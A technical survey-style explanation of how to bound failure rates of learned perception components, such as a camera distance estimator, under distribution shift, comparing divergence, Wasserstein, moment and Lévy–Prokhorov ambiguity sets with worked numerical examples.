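# Distributionally robust probabilistic guarantees for learned components under distribution shift

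## Why a measured failure rate holds only for the data it was measured on

A distributionally robust probabilistic guarantee is an upper limit on a system's failure rate that holds across a family of operating conditions, not only those of the test. Engineers want such limits mainly for learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Nobody writes the rules such a network follows, so they cannot be checked line by line. Engineers instead run the network on test data and count its failures. The resulting failure rate depends on both the network and the test data, so it can change when the data change, even if the network stays the same.

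### A contract for a distance estimator

Safety engineers specify how a component must behave in a contract, which pairs a guarantee with the assumptions it needs. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) use three contracts to specify an automatic emergency brake in *ScenicProver*, a tool for verifying systems with learned parts. The perception system must output a distance to the car ahead that is accurate to within a given error bound. The controller must brake fully when that distance falls below a danger threshold, and full braking must cut the speed by a given amount. In their formal definition, a run of the system satisfies a contract whenever the assumptions imply the guarantee. A run that breaks the assumptions therefore satisfies the contract even if the car crashes.

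Vin and colleagues prove the controller's contract in the proof checker Lean. Such a proof is rarely possible for a camera network, so its contract has to be probabilistic and state how often the estimator may be wrong. That number is usually derived from a safety requirement on the whole system. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the example of an aircraft braking aid that reads No Entry signs from video during taxiing. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The software looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of them. From this Pai derives the requirement that the network miss the sign in at most 10% of single images.

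In a hypothetical example, a car uses a camera-based distance estimator whose contract allows an error of more than 2 m in at most 1% of frames. This requirement is a chance constraint, which means that a condition must hold with at least a stated probability. The permitted 1% is its risk level. The engineers test the estimator on 10,000 frames.

| Condition | Test frames | Failures | Failure rate |
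|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8,000 | 8 | 0.10% |
| Night | 1,500 | 6 | 0.40% |
| Rain | 500 | 16 | 3.20% |
| All | 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% |

The measured rate of 0.30% is well below 1%. But another 10,000 frames from the same source could easily have produced 24 failures, or 37, so the engineers need a margin for luck. Vin and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson limit, which works as follows. Raise the hypothetical failure probability p until 30 or fewer failures in 10,000 frames would turn up only 5% of the time:

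Σ (i = 0 to 30) C(10,000, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(10,000 − i) = 0.05

The solution is about 0.41%, so the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.41%. The 95% means that if they repeated the test many times with fresh frames, at least 95% of the limits they computed would lie above the true probability.

### What more data can fix

The gap between 0.30% and 0.41% is an allowance for sampling error, the error that comes from having finitely many data points. The gap shrinks with more data. The limit falls to 0.33% with 100,000 frames and 300 failures, and to 0.31% with a million frames and 3,000 failures.

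All these figures treat the frames as independent draws, but video frames are not independent. Pai concedes that consecutive images in the aircraft example are correlated, so the binomial model can help set the requirement but cannot verify that the network meets it. If the distance estimator's frames came in runs of ten that always succeed or fail together, the test would amount to 1,000 independent trials with 3 failures, and the upper limit would be about 0.77%. The estimator would still pass, but with most of its margin gone. The added uncertainty is still sampling error, so more drives would reduce it.

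### What more data cannot fix

A trained network that has stopped learning is deterministic. As Pai points out, the same image always gets the same answer, right or wrong. The chance in "failure probability" comes entirely from which images arrive:

Pr(failure) = Σ over inputs x of 1_f(x) · Pr_X(x)

Here 1_f(x) equals 1 if the network f gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Pr_X(x) is the probability of encountering that input. Training fixes the first factor, but the second depends on conditions on the road, and a test can only sample the distribution of inputs as it was at the time.

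Suppose the manufacturer collected its frames in a dry region and sells the car in a wet one. Suppose also that the failure rates in the table and the ratio of day to night among frames without rain stay the same. If 20% of frames have rain, instead of the test's 5%, the overall failure rate is 0.76%, nearly twice the 0.41% limit that the engineers stated with 95% confidence. The rate passes that limit at about 9% rain and violates the contract at about 28%. A million more frames from the dry region would have lowered the engineers' limit to 0.31% but would not have changed the failure rate in the wet region.

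This is distribution shift, a difference between the nominal distribution (here, that of the test data) and the deployment distribution, which the component meets in use. Sampling error can make the problem worse. The 3.2% failure rate in rain comes from only 500 frames, and its 95% upper limit is about 4.8%. If the true rate in rain were 4.8% and the other rates were as measured, the component would break the contract at about 18% rain. Testing on more rainy frames would make the estimated failure rate in rain more precise, but would not help predict how much it will rain in deployment.

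Real detectors show the same pattern. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. Over all validation images it found 16,101 of 24,650 people (0.653). It found 218 of 375 (0.581) in rain at night and 5 of 22 (0.227) in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two cases are few, but enough to show that the pooled figure does not hold in such fog. Herd and colleagues therefore keep a separate contract for each situation and weight the results by how often each situation occurs. With weights from the dataset itself they got 0.653 again, but the stated uncertainty was about 21 times as large. An operator with different weather could use different weights. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of situations multiplies with every condition added, and that a situation nobody listed gets no weight.

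A list of approved conditions is also not enough to predict a failure rate, which depends on how often each condition occurs. For an estimator approved for rain, we would still need to know how often it will rain. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes this argument for language models and reports an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed the model's inferred reliability. The mixes were illustrative and not based on measurements of what users ask.

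Re-weighting corrects only for changes in the mix, but heavier rain or a dirty lens would change the 3.2% itself. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any sequence of known scenarios, such as a drive in and out of the rain. However, it assumes that the distribution of perception errors depends only on the current condition and the system's state, and it leaves gradual shifts to future work.

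A system's success rate can fall far below its verified minimum when the data changes. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, simulated an agent that steers towards a waypoint using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. They verified that it would succeed with probability at least 0.58, and under the original noise it succeeded in every run. Then they added a constant bias to the estimates. In an arena 12 units wide, the success rate was 50.5% with a bias of 2.45 units and 2.5% with a bias of 3.00 units. These cases show how large the shortfall can be, but they can't be used to estimate how often guarantees fail, because Peper and colleagues labelled an environment as shifted only if its measured success rate clearly fell outside the verified range.

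A small change in a component's failure rate can also cause a proportionally larger change in the system's. In Pai's binomial model, a miss rate of 10% per image gives about a 0.005% chance of missing the sign altogether. Doubling the miss rate to 20% raises that chance to about 0.39%, roughly twenty times the allowed figure. Pai therefore ties the failure probability to the period over which engineers expect the inputs to stay stable.

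### Guarantees about a model and guarantees about the deployed system

Researchers acknowledge this limit in their discussion sections. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, says that its guarantee makes sense only while the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) limits its results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment.

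Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined such conditions in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Their central distinction is between an abstract guarantee, which is a property of a model together with the data used to build and check it, and an operational guarantee, which is a property of the real system in its real environment. An assumption connects the two, so that if the abstract guarantee holds and the assumption is true, the operational guarantee follows.

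For the distance estimator, "at most 0.41% on frames drawn like the test frames" is an abstract claim. It supports the operational claim "at most 0.41% on the road next winter" only if there is "no distribution shift", meaning that what the system observes in use follows the same distribution as the offline data. Li and colleagues use this assumption as an example in their survey, taking it from work on runtime monitors that use conformal prediction, a method for attaching calibrated error margins to predictions. When the assumption fails, the monitor's stated confidence is no longer trustworthy, but a statistical test can refute the assumption.

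Few of the surveyed papers state conditions of this kind for their sensors and networks. Of the labels Li and colleagues gave to assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting it than of those supporting feasibility or performance. Assumptions about neural networks were rare even when a network was part of the control loop; most papers covered the network in a general statement about the model. Li and colleagues coded the papers by hand, and they acknowledge that their broad label for system abstraction may have absorbed some perception and neural assumptions and that page limits may explain some omissions. The survey is therefore better evidence of how researchers write up guarantees than of what engineers check before they deploy a system.

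Li and colleagues recommend that authors report the two kinds of chance separately, in a nested form. For the estimator this reads:

Pr over test sets [ Pr over frames (error at most 2 m) ≥ 99.59% ] ≥ 95%

Any system-level claim based on this statement must include its assumptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this point about probabilistic component contracts in general. Here the assumption is that the frames on the road come from the same distribution as the frames in the test.

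### Replacing one distribution by a set

Distributionally robust methods weaken that assumption. The engineer specifies a set of distributions around the nominal one, called the ambiguity set. Its radius is the largest distance from the nominal distribution that the set allows. If the deployment distribution lies in the set, the failure probability is at most b, the worst-case failure probability over the set. For the estimator to meet its chance constraint robustly, b must be no more than 1%.

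A small set is easy to work out by hand. Let it contain every mix of day, night and rain that differs from the test mix by moving at most 15% of all frames from one condition to another, with the failure rates as measured. The worst member moves all 15% from day, the safest condition, to rain, the most dangerous:

b = 0.30% + 0.15 × (3.20% − 0.10%) = 0.765%

The estimator passes, and would pass at any radius below about 22.6% of frames. A complete claim would also include a margin for sampling error in the three rates.

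In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) derive a bound for learned controllers that separates the error due to finite data from the error due to distribution shift. They say the usual assumption that training and deployment distributions match is often unrealistic. With high probability over the training data, the worst-case expected loss, averaged over a randomised choice of controller, is at most the average training loss plus an allowance for finite data plus L · ρ. Here ρ is the radius and L measures how strongly the loss can respond to a change in the disturbances acting on the system. The allowance for finite data shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. L · ρ does not contain the number of samples, so only a less sensitive controller or a smaller radius can reduce it.

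A smaller radius reduces conservatism, which means giving up performance or rejecting safe options to cover distributions that never occur. Which changes the set allows matters as much as its size. If 15% of the estimator's frames could turn into anything, including images it always gets wrong, the bound would jump from 0.765% to 15.3%, too high for any braking system to use. The narrower set keeps the bound at 0.765% by excluding most of what might happen. If next winter brought 40% rain, the deployment distribution would lie outside the set, and the estimator would fail in about 1.4% of frames. The guarantee would still be formally true, because it covers only distributions inside the set.

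## Choosing which changes of distribution to guard against

The images from a camera in use can change in different ways. A lens slightly out of focus alters every image a little. More night driving changes how often each kind of image appears, but not the images themselves. A new kind of vehicle produces images unlike any in the test. No standard set of distributions handles all of these changes well, so the engineer has to decide which ones to expect before choosing a set.

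Below, P is the nominal distribution and Q is a candidate deployment distribution. Most of the sets are balls, which contain every Q within a given radius of P, and the balls differ in their measure of distance.

### Reweighting known cases

An f-divergence compares the probabilities qᵢ and pᵢ that Q and P give to the same case i:

D(Q, P) = Σ pᵢ · f(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so D is zero when the two distributions agree. For continuous quantities, densities replace probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. Different choices of f give total variation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the chi-squared divergence and (after a square root) the Hellinger distance. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) compares these four with a bound on the density ratio, which limits how many times more likely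 any case may become.

The table shows all five applied to the distance estimator, whose test frames were 80% day, 15% night and 5% rain. In the last column, 1% of the frames show snow, which did not appear in the test frames.

| Measure | Formula | 15% of frames move from day to night | 15% of frames move from day to rain | 1% of frames become snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|qᵢ − pᵢ\| | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
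| Hellinger | √( Σ (√qᵢ − √pᵢ)² ) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Kullback–Leibler | Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) | 0.07 | 0.14 | infinite |
| Chi-squared | Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ | 0.18 | 0.48 | infinite |
| Density ratio | largest qᵢ / pᵢ | 2 | 4 | infinite |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. It equals the share of frames that change category, so it is the same for both 15% moves. The other measures are larger for the move to rain, because rain becomes four times as common and night only twice. A density-ratio bound is the easiest to explain to an operator: "no condition will be more than four times as common as in the test".

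Radii are not comparable across measures. Heinlein and colleagues looked for the smallest ball around a normal distribution containing 25 others, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. The radius was 0.19 for Kullback–Leibler, 0.23 for Hellinger, 0.24 for total variation, 0.36 for chi-squared and 2.05 for the density ratio.

The density ratio is also sensitive to the tails. In the same experiment the best centre had a standard deviation of 2.03, because the nominal distribution must be wider than those the bound has to cover. If a sensor's noise is normal and its mean drifts by a millimetre while its spread stays the same, the ratio grows without limit far from the mean, so no density-ratio ball of finite radius contains the drifted noise, even though its total variation distance from the original may be tiny.

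### The support problem

Kullback–Leibler, chi-squared and density-ratio balls of any finite radius exclude every distribution Q that gives positive probability to an event with nominal probability zero. For the f-divergences, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace this to how fast f grows. If f(t) grows faster than linearly, as it does for Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared, any such Q has infinite divergence from the nominal distribution. For total variation and Hellinger, the divergence remains finite.

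With three labelled conditions, the restriction rules out snow, but it rules out far more when the ball is centred on raw samples. A test set of 10,000 frames gives each frame a probability of 1/10,000 and every other image zero, so the distributions in the ball can only reweight those frames. They give no probability to a photograph of the same street taken a second later. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) point out in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that a Kullback–Leibler ball around discrete data contains no continuous distribution. If the frames came from a continuous distribution, the ball excludes that distribution even when nothing has shifted. Kuhn and colleagues cite results showing that some f-divergence balls around raw samples still yield sound confidence limits on an average loss when their radius shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the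 number of samples, though these limits allow for sampling error and not for new inputs.

One fix is to group the frames into conditions, as the table does. Changing the weight on "rain" then covers every rainy frame, seen or unseen, provided the failure rate within rain stays at 3.2%. A second fix is to fit a smooth density that gives every possible value some probability. This is practical for a few sensor readings but hard for images. *3D-Learning* (2026) instead uses a diffusion model, a generative network, to search for the worst-case distribution, because divergence balls give limited robustness when test inputs fall outside the training support.

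Swapping P and Q in the Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared formula also allows new cases, but requires every nominal case to keep some probability. Papers name these versions inconsistently. Kuhn and colleagues call the table's chi-squared formula "Pearson" and the swapped one "Neyman", while Heinlein and colleagues call the table's formula "Neyman". Many papers also restrict total variation balls to the nominal support, and Heinlein and colleagues assume shared support for all their measures. An engineer who borrows a bound therefore has to check its formula and support assumption.

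Total variation and Hellinger balls without that restriction allow new inputs of any kind. A total variation radius of 0.01 allows 1% of frames to become snow or, equally, black rectangles. Gao and Kleywegt make this objection to the swapped Kullback–Leibler ball, where the share of new cases depends on the radius but not on how extreme those cases are.

They illustrate the cause with a photograph from a camera that loses contrast, comparing its histogram of grey levels with those of the true image and a version too dark to show much detail. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any divergence ball around the photograph's histogram that contains the true histogram also contains the dark one. This happens because an f-divergence compares probabilities only at the same grey level and ignores how close different levels are. A Wasserstein distance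 accounts for that closeness and ranks the images correctly, at 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one.

### Moving cases

The Wasserstein distance treats P as a pile of sand that someone must reshape into Q. A transport plan γ specifies how much probability goes from each input x to each input x′, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs. The distance between the distributions is the cost of the cheapest plan:

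W₁(P, Q) = min over γ of E[d(x, x′)]

W₂(P, Q) = min over γ of √( E[d(x, x′)²] )

W∞(P, Q) = min over γ of the longest move in γ

Suppose that d measures added blur in pixels and that the radius is 0.2 pixels. All three balls let every frame blur by 0.2 pixels. If 99% of frames stay unchanged, the W₂ ball lets the other 1% blur by 2 pixels, and the W₁ ball lets them blur by 20 pixels. A W∞ ball suits a change with a known maximum on every frame, such as a small focusing or calibration error. A W₁ ball suits a change that is usually negligible and occasionally severe, such as drops of water on the lens. A W₂ ball lies between them, because squaring the distance penalizes long moves more heavily than W₁ does but doesn't cap them. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes the order as an index of "image-wise flexibility". The choice of pixel norm separately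 determines how freely the change can concentrate on a few pixels within an image.

Wasserstein balls can include distributions with new inputs, but they handle changes in the mix of existing inputs badly. Raising the share of night frames by 15 percentage points requires moving 15% of the probability mass from day frames to night frames. If every day frame lies at distance D from every night frame, the W₁ radius must be at least 0.15 · D and the W∞ radius at least D. A W∞ ball of radius D would also allow every day frame to become a night frame, or every frame to become some other input at the same distance.

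### Choosing the distance between inputs

The distance d determines which new inputs count as near, and the difference between pixel values is a poor choice of d for images. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a barely noticeable rotation or translation can produce a large pixel distance. Two images from different categories can also be very close in pixel distance. For the distance estimator, a small shift of the camera could produce a larger pixel distance than erasing a distant car, although only erasing the car changes the correct answer.

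Images with the same pixel error can also differ greatly in how damaged they look. In an example from *JLD* (2026), people scored a brightened image 4.4 and a blurred image with the same pixel error 1.2, where higher scores mean milder damage. Researchers have trained networks to measure distance more as people do, but *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes too small for people to see often overturn these networks' results. Even a distance that agreed with human viewers would not be enough to decide which changes to guard against, because an estimator can fail on an image that looks fine to a person.

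It is safer to measure distance in the physical quantity that is expected to change. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) does this for an image classifier, with certificates for Wasserstein shifts in colour, in hue, and in brightness and saturation. An engineer can then check the radius against a camera's specification. However, the certificate covers no change outside the chosen quantities, so one for brightness does not cover a cracked lens.

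The distance must also cover the correct answers. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses the following cost for an input x with label y:

d = ‖x − x′‖ + κ · 1{y ≠ y′}

The constant κ is the penalty for changing a label while leaving the input unchanged. If κ is small, the ball contains many examples that count as failures only because their labels are wrong. An infinite κ forbids label changes, which suits blur because blur does not alter the true distance to the car ahead. Since that distance is a number rather than a class, it would make sense for a finite penalty for the estimator to be proportional to the change in metres.

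A single radius can still be too coarse when some changes are more likely than others. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) replaces it with a vector of transport budgets, which allows finer control but also requires the engineer to justify more numbers.

### Fixing the mean and covariance

For a low-dimensional quantity, such as the estimator's error in metres, an engineer may know only the average and the spread. The Chebyshev set contains every distribution with a given mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

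E_Q[x] = μ and E_Q[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ] = Σ

Kuhn and colleagues also describe a looser version, due to Delage and Ye, for moments estimated from data:

(E_Q[x] − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (E_Q[x] − μ) ≤ γ₁ and E_Q[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ] ⪯ γ₂ Σ

The first condition keeps the new mean within an ellipsoid around the old one. The second limits the mean squared deviation from the old mean, in every direction, to γ₂ times its old value. Together, they describe a sensor whose bias and noise may drift within limits while the shape of its error distribution is unknown.

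Allowing distributions of any shape greatly raises the worst-case failure rate. Suppose the estimator's error has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 m. Under a normal distribution, errors of 2 m or more occur in about 0.006% of frames. The Chebyshev set also contains a distribution with 3.125% of its probability at −2 m, 3.125% at +2 m and the rest at zero, which gives a failure rate of 6.25%. To meet the 1% contract for every distribution in the set, the engineers would have to cut the standard deviation to 0.2 m.

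Gao and Kleywegt find it odd to assume that someone knows a distribution's moments exactly but nothing else about it. Kuhn and colleagues add that moment sets always include implausible distributions, whereas an engineer with plenty of data can shrink a ball of distributions towards its centre.

### Moving every case a little and a few cases anywhere

A fleet of cars with slightly dirty lenses may also meet a few vehicles of a new kind. A W∞ ball covers the dirt but not the vehicles, and a total variation ball does the reverse. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball combines the two, with one limit ε on distance and another limit ρ on the share of cases that may exceed it. It contains every Q for which

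min over γ of Pr[ d(x, x′) > ε ] ≤ ρ

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prove that this ball contains exactly the distributions that one can reach from P in two steps:

1. Move every point by at most ε. The result is a distribution P̃ with W∞(P, P̃) ≤ ε.
2. Take at most a share ρ of the probability in P̃ and put it anywhere. The result is Q, with total variation between P̃ and Q of at most ρ.

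The proof splits the optimal transport plan into moves of at most ε and longer moves. Making only the short moves gives P̃. Moving the remaining probability, which is at most ρ, to its destination then gives Q. Conversely, combining the two steps gives a plan in which at most ρ of the probability moves further than ε.

Aolaritei and colleagues also write the result in terms of single inputs. If X comes from P, an input from Q has the form

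X′ = X + N with B = 0, or X′ = C with B = 1

where N is a disturbance no larger than ε, C is completely arbitrary, and B equals 1 with probability at most ρ. All of these may depend on each other and on X. The replaced frames can therefore be precisely those that the estimator used to get right. Setting ε = 0 leaves a total variation ball of radius ρ, and setting ρ = 0 leaves a W∞ ball of radius ε. When ρ is positive, the ball includes inputs that were impossible under P.

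For the estimator, let ε be 0.2 pixels of blur and ρ be 0.5% of frames. If that much blur causes no new failures, the failure rate can rise from 0.30% to at most 0.80%, ignoring sampling error. Any ρ above 0.7% would break the contract.

The classical Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which Kuhn and colleagues define, uses the same number for ε and ρ. A radius of 0.01 then means both 1% of frames and 0.01 units of distance, so switching from pixels to millimetres changes the balance between them. The version with two separate limits avoids this problem. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses that version for safe planning, and *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) discusses it alongside the W∞ ball as a model of shift for prediction sets.

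A change in the mix of conditions can still require too large a ρ. Unless rainy frames lie within ε of dry ones, covering a rise in rain from 5% to 20% requires a ρ of 15%, far above the 1% risk level. A smaller ρ is enough if we first reweight the conditions and then put a Lévy–Prokhorov ball around each reweighted distribution. The estimator's worst-case failure probability is 0.765% under a 15% reweighting, so ρ can be at most 0.235% if the total is to stay within the 1% risk level.

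| Expected change | Suitable set | Data needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight blur or miscalibration of every frame | W∞ ball | Largest change per frame, from specifications or paired images | A few frames beyond the limit put the deployment distribution outside the set |
| Usually small changes, sometimes large ones | W₁ or W₂ ball | Typical size of the change, and a distance that reflects what makes the component fail | With a poor distance, harmless changes look large and dangerous ones small |
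| More night or rain | Kullback–Leibler, chi-squared or density-ratio ball over labelled conditions | Enough test frames in every condition, and limits on the future mix | Excludes untested conditions and assumes fixed failure rates within each condition |
| A few inputs of a new kind | Total variation or Hellinger ball, not restricted to the nominal support | Upper limit on the share of new inputs | Every new input may count as a failure, so the share must stay below the risk level |
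| Drift in the bias or noise of a numerical output | Mean-and-covariance set | Reliable limits on both moments in deployment | Implausible distributions with a few extreme values dominate the bound |
| Small changes everywhere and a few new inputs | Lévy–Prokhorov ball | Largest ordinary change, and upper limit on the share of exceptions | A change of mix uses up the share meant for exceptions |

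## Computing the worst-case failure probability

Once the engineers have chosen a set and a radius, they need the highest failure probability of any distribution in the set. The component stays fixed, and only the distribution of inputs changes. Motion planners have a harder problem, because they must search for the best plan under a limit on this probability. If the set only allows inputs to be reweighted, the result depends only on the nominal failure probability. If the set allows inputs to move, the result also depends on how close the passing inputs are to failing.

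### Reweighting the frames

Let p be the nominal failure probability and q the failure probability under another distribution. The cheapest way to raise q is to scale up all failing frames by one factor and scale down all passing frames by another. Because f is convex, no uneven scaling with the same q has a smaller divergence. The sum over all cases therefore shrinks to two terms, one for failing and one for passing frames:

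D = p · f(q / p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The worst-case failure probability b is the largest q for which D stays within the radius r. For total variation, this gives b = p + r. A bound M on the density ratio gives b = M · p. (Both stop at 1.) For Kullback–Leibler, b is the solution above p of

b · ln(b / p) + (1 − b) · ln((1 − b) / (1 − p)) = r

which a few steps of bisection will find. The table starts from the distance estimator's 95% upper limit, p = 0.41%.

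| Set | Radius | Worst case b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.005 | p + r | 0.91% |
| Total variation | 0.01 | p + r | 1.41% |
| Density ratio | 2 | M · p | 0.82% |
| Chi-squared | 0.01 | p + √(r · p · (1 − p)) | 1.05% |
| Hellinger | 0.05 | at most (√p + r)² | 1.30% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.01 | solution of the equation above | 1.60% |

Only total variation at 0.005 and the density ratio keep the estimator within its 1% contract. The table is not a ranking of the measures, because the radius means something different for each. A Kullback–Leibler radius as small as 0.01 almost quadruples the failure probability. Kuhn and colleagues show that, among distributions within a Kullback–Leibler radius r of a normal distribution, the one with the worst mean shifts it by √(2r) standard deviations. At r = 0.01, that is a bias of 7 cm for an error with a standard deviation of 0.5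 m.

The engineers should use the upper limit of 0.41% for p in the formulas, not the measured 0.30%. Each result increases with p, so b holds with the same 95% confidence as the limit on p. The choice matters most when a test finds no failures, because the density-ratio, chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler formulas all return zero at p = 0, whatever the radius. For zero failures in 10,000 independent frames, the engineers should use the upper limit of 0.03%.

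Some contracts limit an average loss, such as the mean error in metres, instead of a failure rate. For a total variation ball, Kuhn and colleagues give the worst-case average as

r · (largest possible loss) + (1 − r) · (average loss over the worst 1 − r of frames)

The average in the second term is a conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over a stated worst share of outcomes. The worst distribution drops the share r of frames with the smallest losses and puts that probability on the largest possible loss. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the expression reduces to p + r. The corresponding formula for Kullback–Leibler is the minimum over λ > 0 of

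λ · r + λ · ln E[exp(loss / λ)]

Every positive λ gives a valid upper bound, so a stated result is easy to check. For the estimator, the bound is 1.60% at λ = 0.73 and 1.70% at an untuned λ = 1.

### Moving the frames nearest to failure

A Wasserstein ball requires a different calculation, because it moves frames instead of reweighting them. It is simplest to measure the movement in the estimator's error. A frame fails if its error exceeds 2 m, so a frame with an error of 1.8 m has a margin of 0.2 m. A radius of 2.5 mm for the W₁ ball then means that the errors shift by 2.5 mm per frame on average. (Converting a radius in pixels of blur into metres of error takes a separate limit on how strongly the network responds to blur.)

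An average movement of 2.5 mm over 10,000 test frames gives a total budget of 25 m. Every passing frame that crosses the limit adds one failure, however far it had to move. The worst case therefore comes from moving the passing frames with the smallest margins, each only as far as the limit. Suppose the 100 passing frames nearest the limit, which are 1% of the test, have an average margin of 0.25 m. Moving them all takes 100 × 0.25 m = 25 m, exactly the budget. Failures rise from 30 to 130, and the failure rate from 0.3% to 1.3%.

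*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) uses this argument to calculate the exact worst case around a set of samples. Samples that already fail stay where they are, and the others move into the failure set, nearest first, until the radius is used up. If that happens partway through a sample, only part of its probability moves. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) gets the same result for smoothly varying distances by enlarging the failure set by a fixed distance and taking the nominal probability of the enlarged set. The distance is set so that moving everything within it into the failure set uses up the radius. If the margins of the estimator's 100 frames are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 m, that distance is 0.5 m.

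We can check a contract without calculating b. According to *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022), a chance constraint with risk level ε holds throughout the ball exactly when the sum of the εN smallest distances to failure, divided by N, exceeds the radius. For the estimator, εN is 100 frames. Thirty of these already fail, so their distance is zero. With evenly spread margins, the other 70 distances add up to 12.25 m. Dividing by N gives about 1.2 mm, and the contract holds for any radius below that.

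Even a very small radius noticeably raises the worst-case failure probability. When margins are evenly spread, the average shift needed to cause new failures grows with the square of their number, because each additional frame lies deeper inside the limit. An average shift of 0.1 mm is enough to cause 20 new failures, which raises the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.5%.

The increase in failure probability comes from concentrating the shift on a few frames. A W∞ ball prevents this by limiting how far each frame can move, so a radius of 2.5 mm would cause at most one new failure. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case failure probability over such a ball is the nominal probability of lying within the ball's radius of a failure. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball also lets a share ρ of frames move anywhere, which adds ρ to the worst case.

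A change in the world could affect exactly the frames that were about to fail. For example, a distant car in heavy rain plausibly has both a small margin and a large response to a dirty lens. An engineer who can rule out such a coincidence should choose a narrower set.

### From an average loss to a failure rate

For an average loss, a much simpler bound is available. Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant L, so that moving a frame by a distance d changes its loss by at most L · d. If the average movement is at most r, the average loss changes by at most L · r:

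worst-case expected loss ≤ nominal expected loss + L · r

*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the bound for any loss with a finite Lipschitz constant. The bound is exact if the loss is also convex and frames may move any distance. Kuhn and colleagues show this by moving a smaller and smaller share of the probability further and further.

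If the loss is the estimator's absolute error, and this averages 0.40 m, then a 2.5 mm radius raises the worst-case average to only 0.4025 m, because the loss is convex with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The same radius raised the failure rate from 0.3% to 1.3%. An estimator's average error can therefore barely change under a shift that more than quadruples its failure rate.

The Lipschitz bound does not apply directly to failures. A pass/fail loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the 2 m limit, and frames on either side of the limit can be arbitrarily close together, so the loss has no finite Lipschitz constant L.

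The remedy is a buffer of width w just inside the limit. Let the loss be 1 for failing frames and 0 for frames with a margin of at least w, and let it rise in a straight line in between. This ramp is never lower than the pass/fail loss, so its average is at least the failure rate, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/w. The Lipschitz bound then gives

b ≤ average of the ramp + r / w

A cruder version counts every frame in the buffer as a full failure:

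b ≤ Pr(frame fails or has a margin of at most w) + r / w

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) proves the cruder version without a ramp. A frame that fails after moving at most w was already failing or in the buffer before the shift. If the average movement is r, then by Markov's inequality at most a share r / w of frames can have moved further than w. The failure probability after the shift is therefore at most the share of frames that were already failing or in the buffer, plus r / w. In effect, the argument puts the W₁ ball inside a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ε = w and ρ = r / w.

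For the estimator with evenly spread margins and a radius of 2.5 mm, the two versions give:

| Buffer width w | Frames failing or in the buffer | r / w | Cruder bound | Ramp bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.50% | 2.50% | 3.00% | 2.90% |
| 0.25 m | 0.80% | 1.00% | 1.80% | 1.55% |
| 0.35 m | 1.00% | 0.71% | 1.71% | 1.36% |
| 0.50 m | 1.30% | 0.50% | 1.80% | 1.30% |

Widening the buffer shrinks the added term but includes more harmless frames. At the best width, the ramp gives the exact worst case of 1.30%. The cruder bound never gets below about 1.7%, and under the 1% contract it would allow the estimator a radius of only 0.6 mm, half the exact limit of 1.2 mm.

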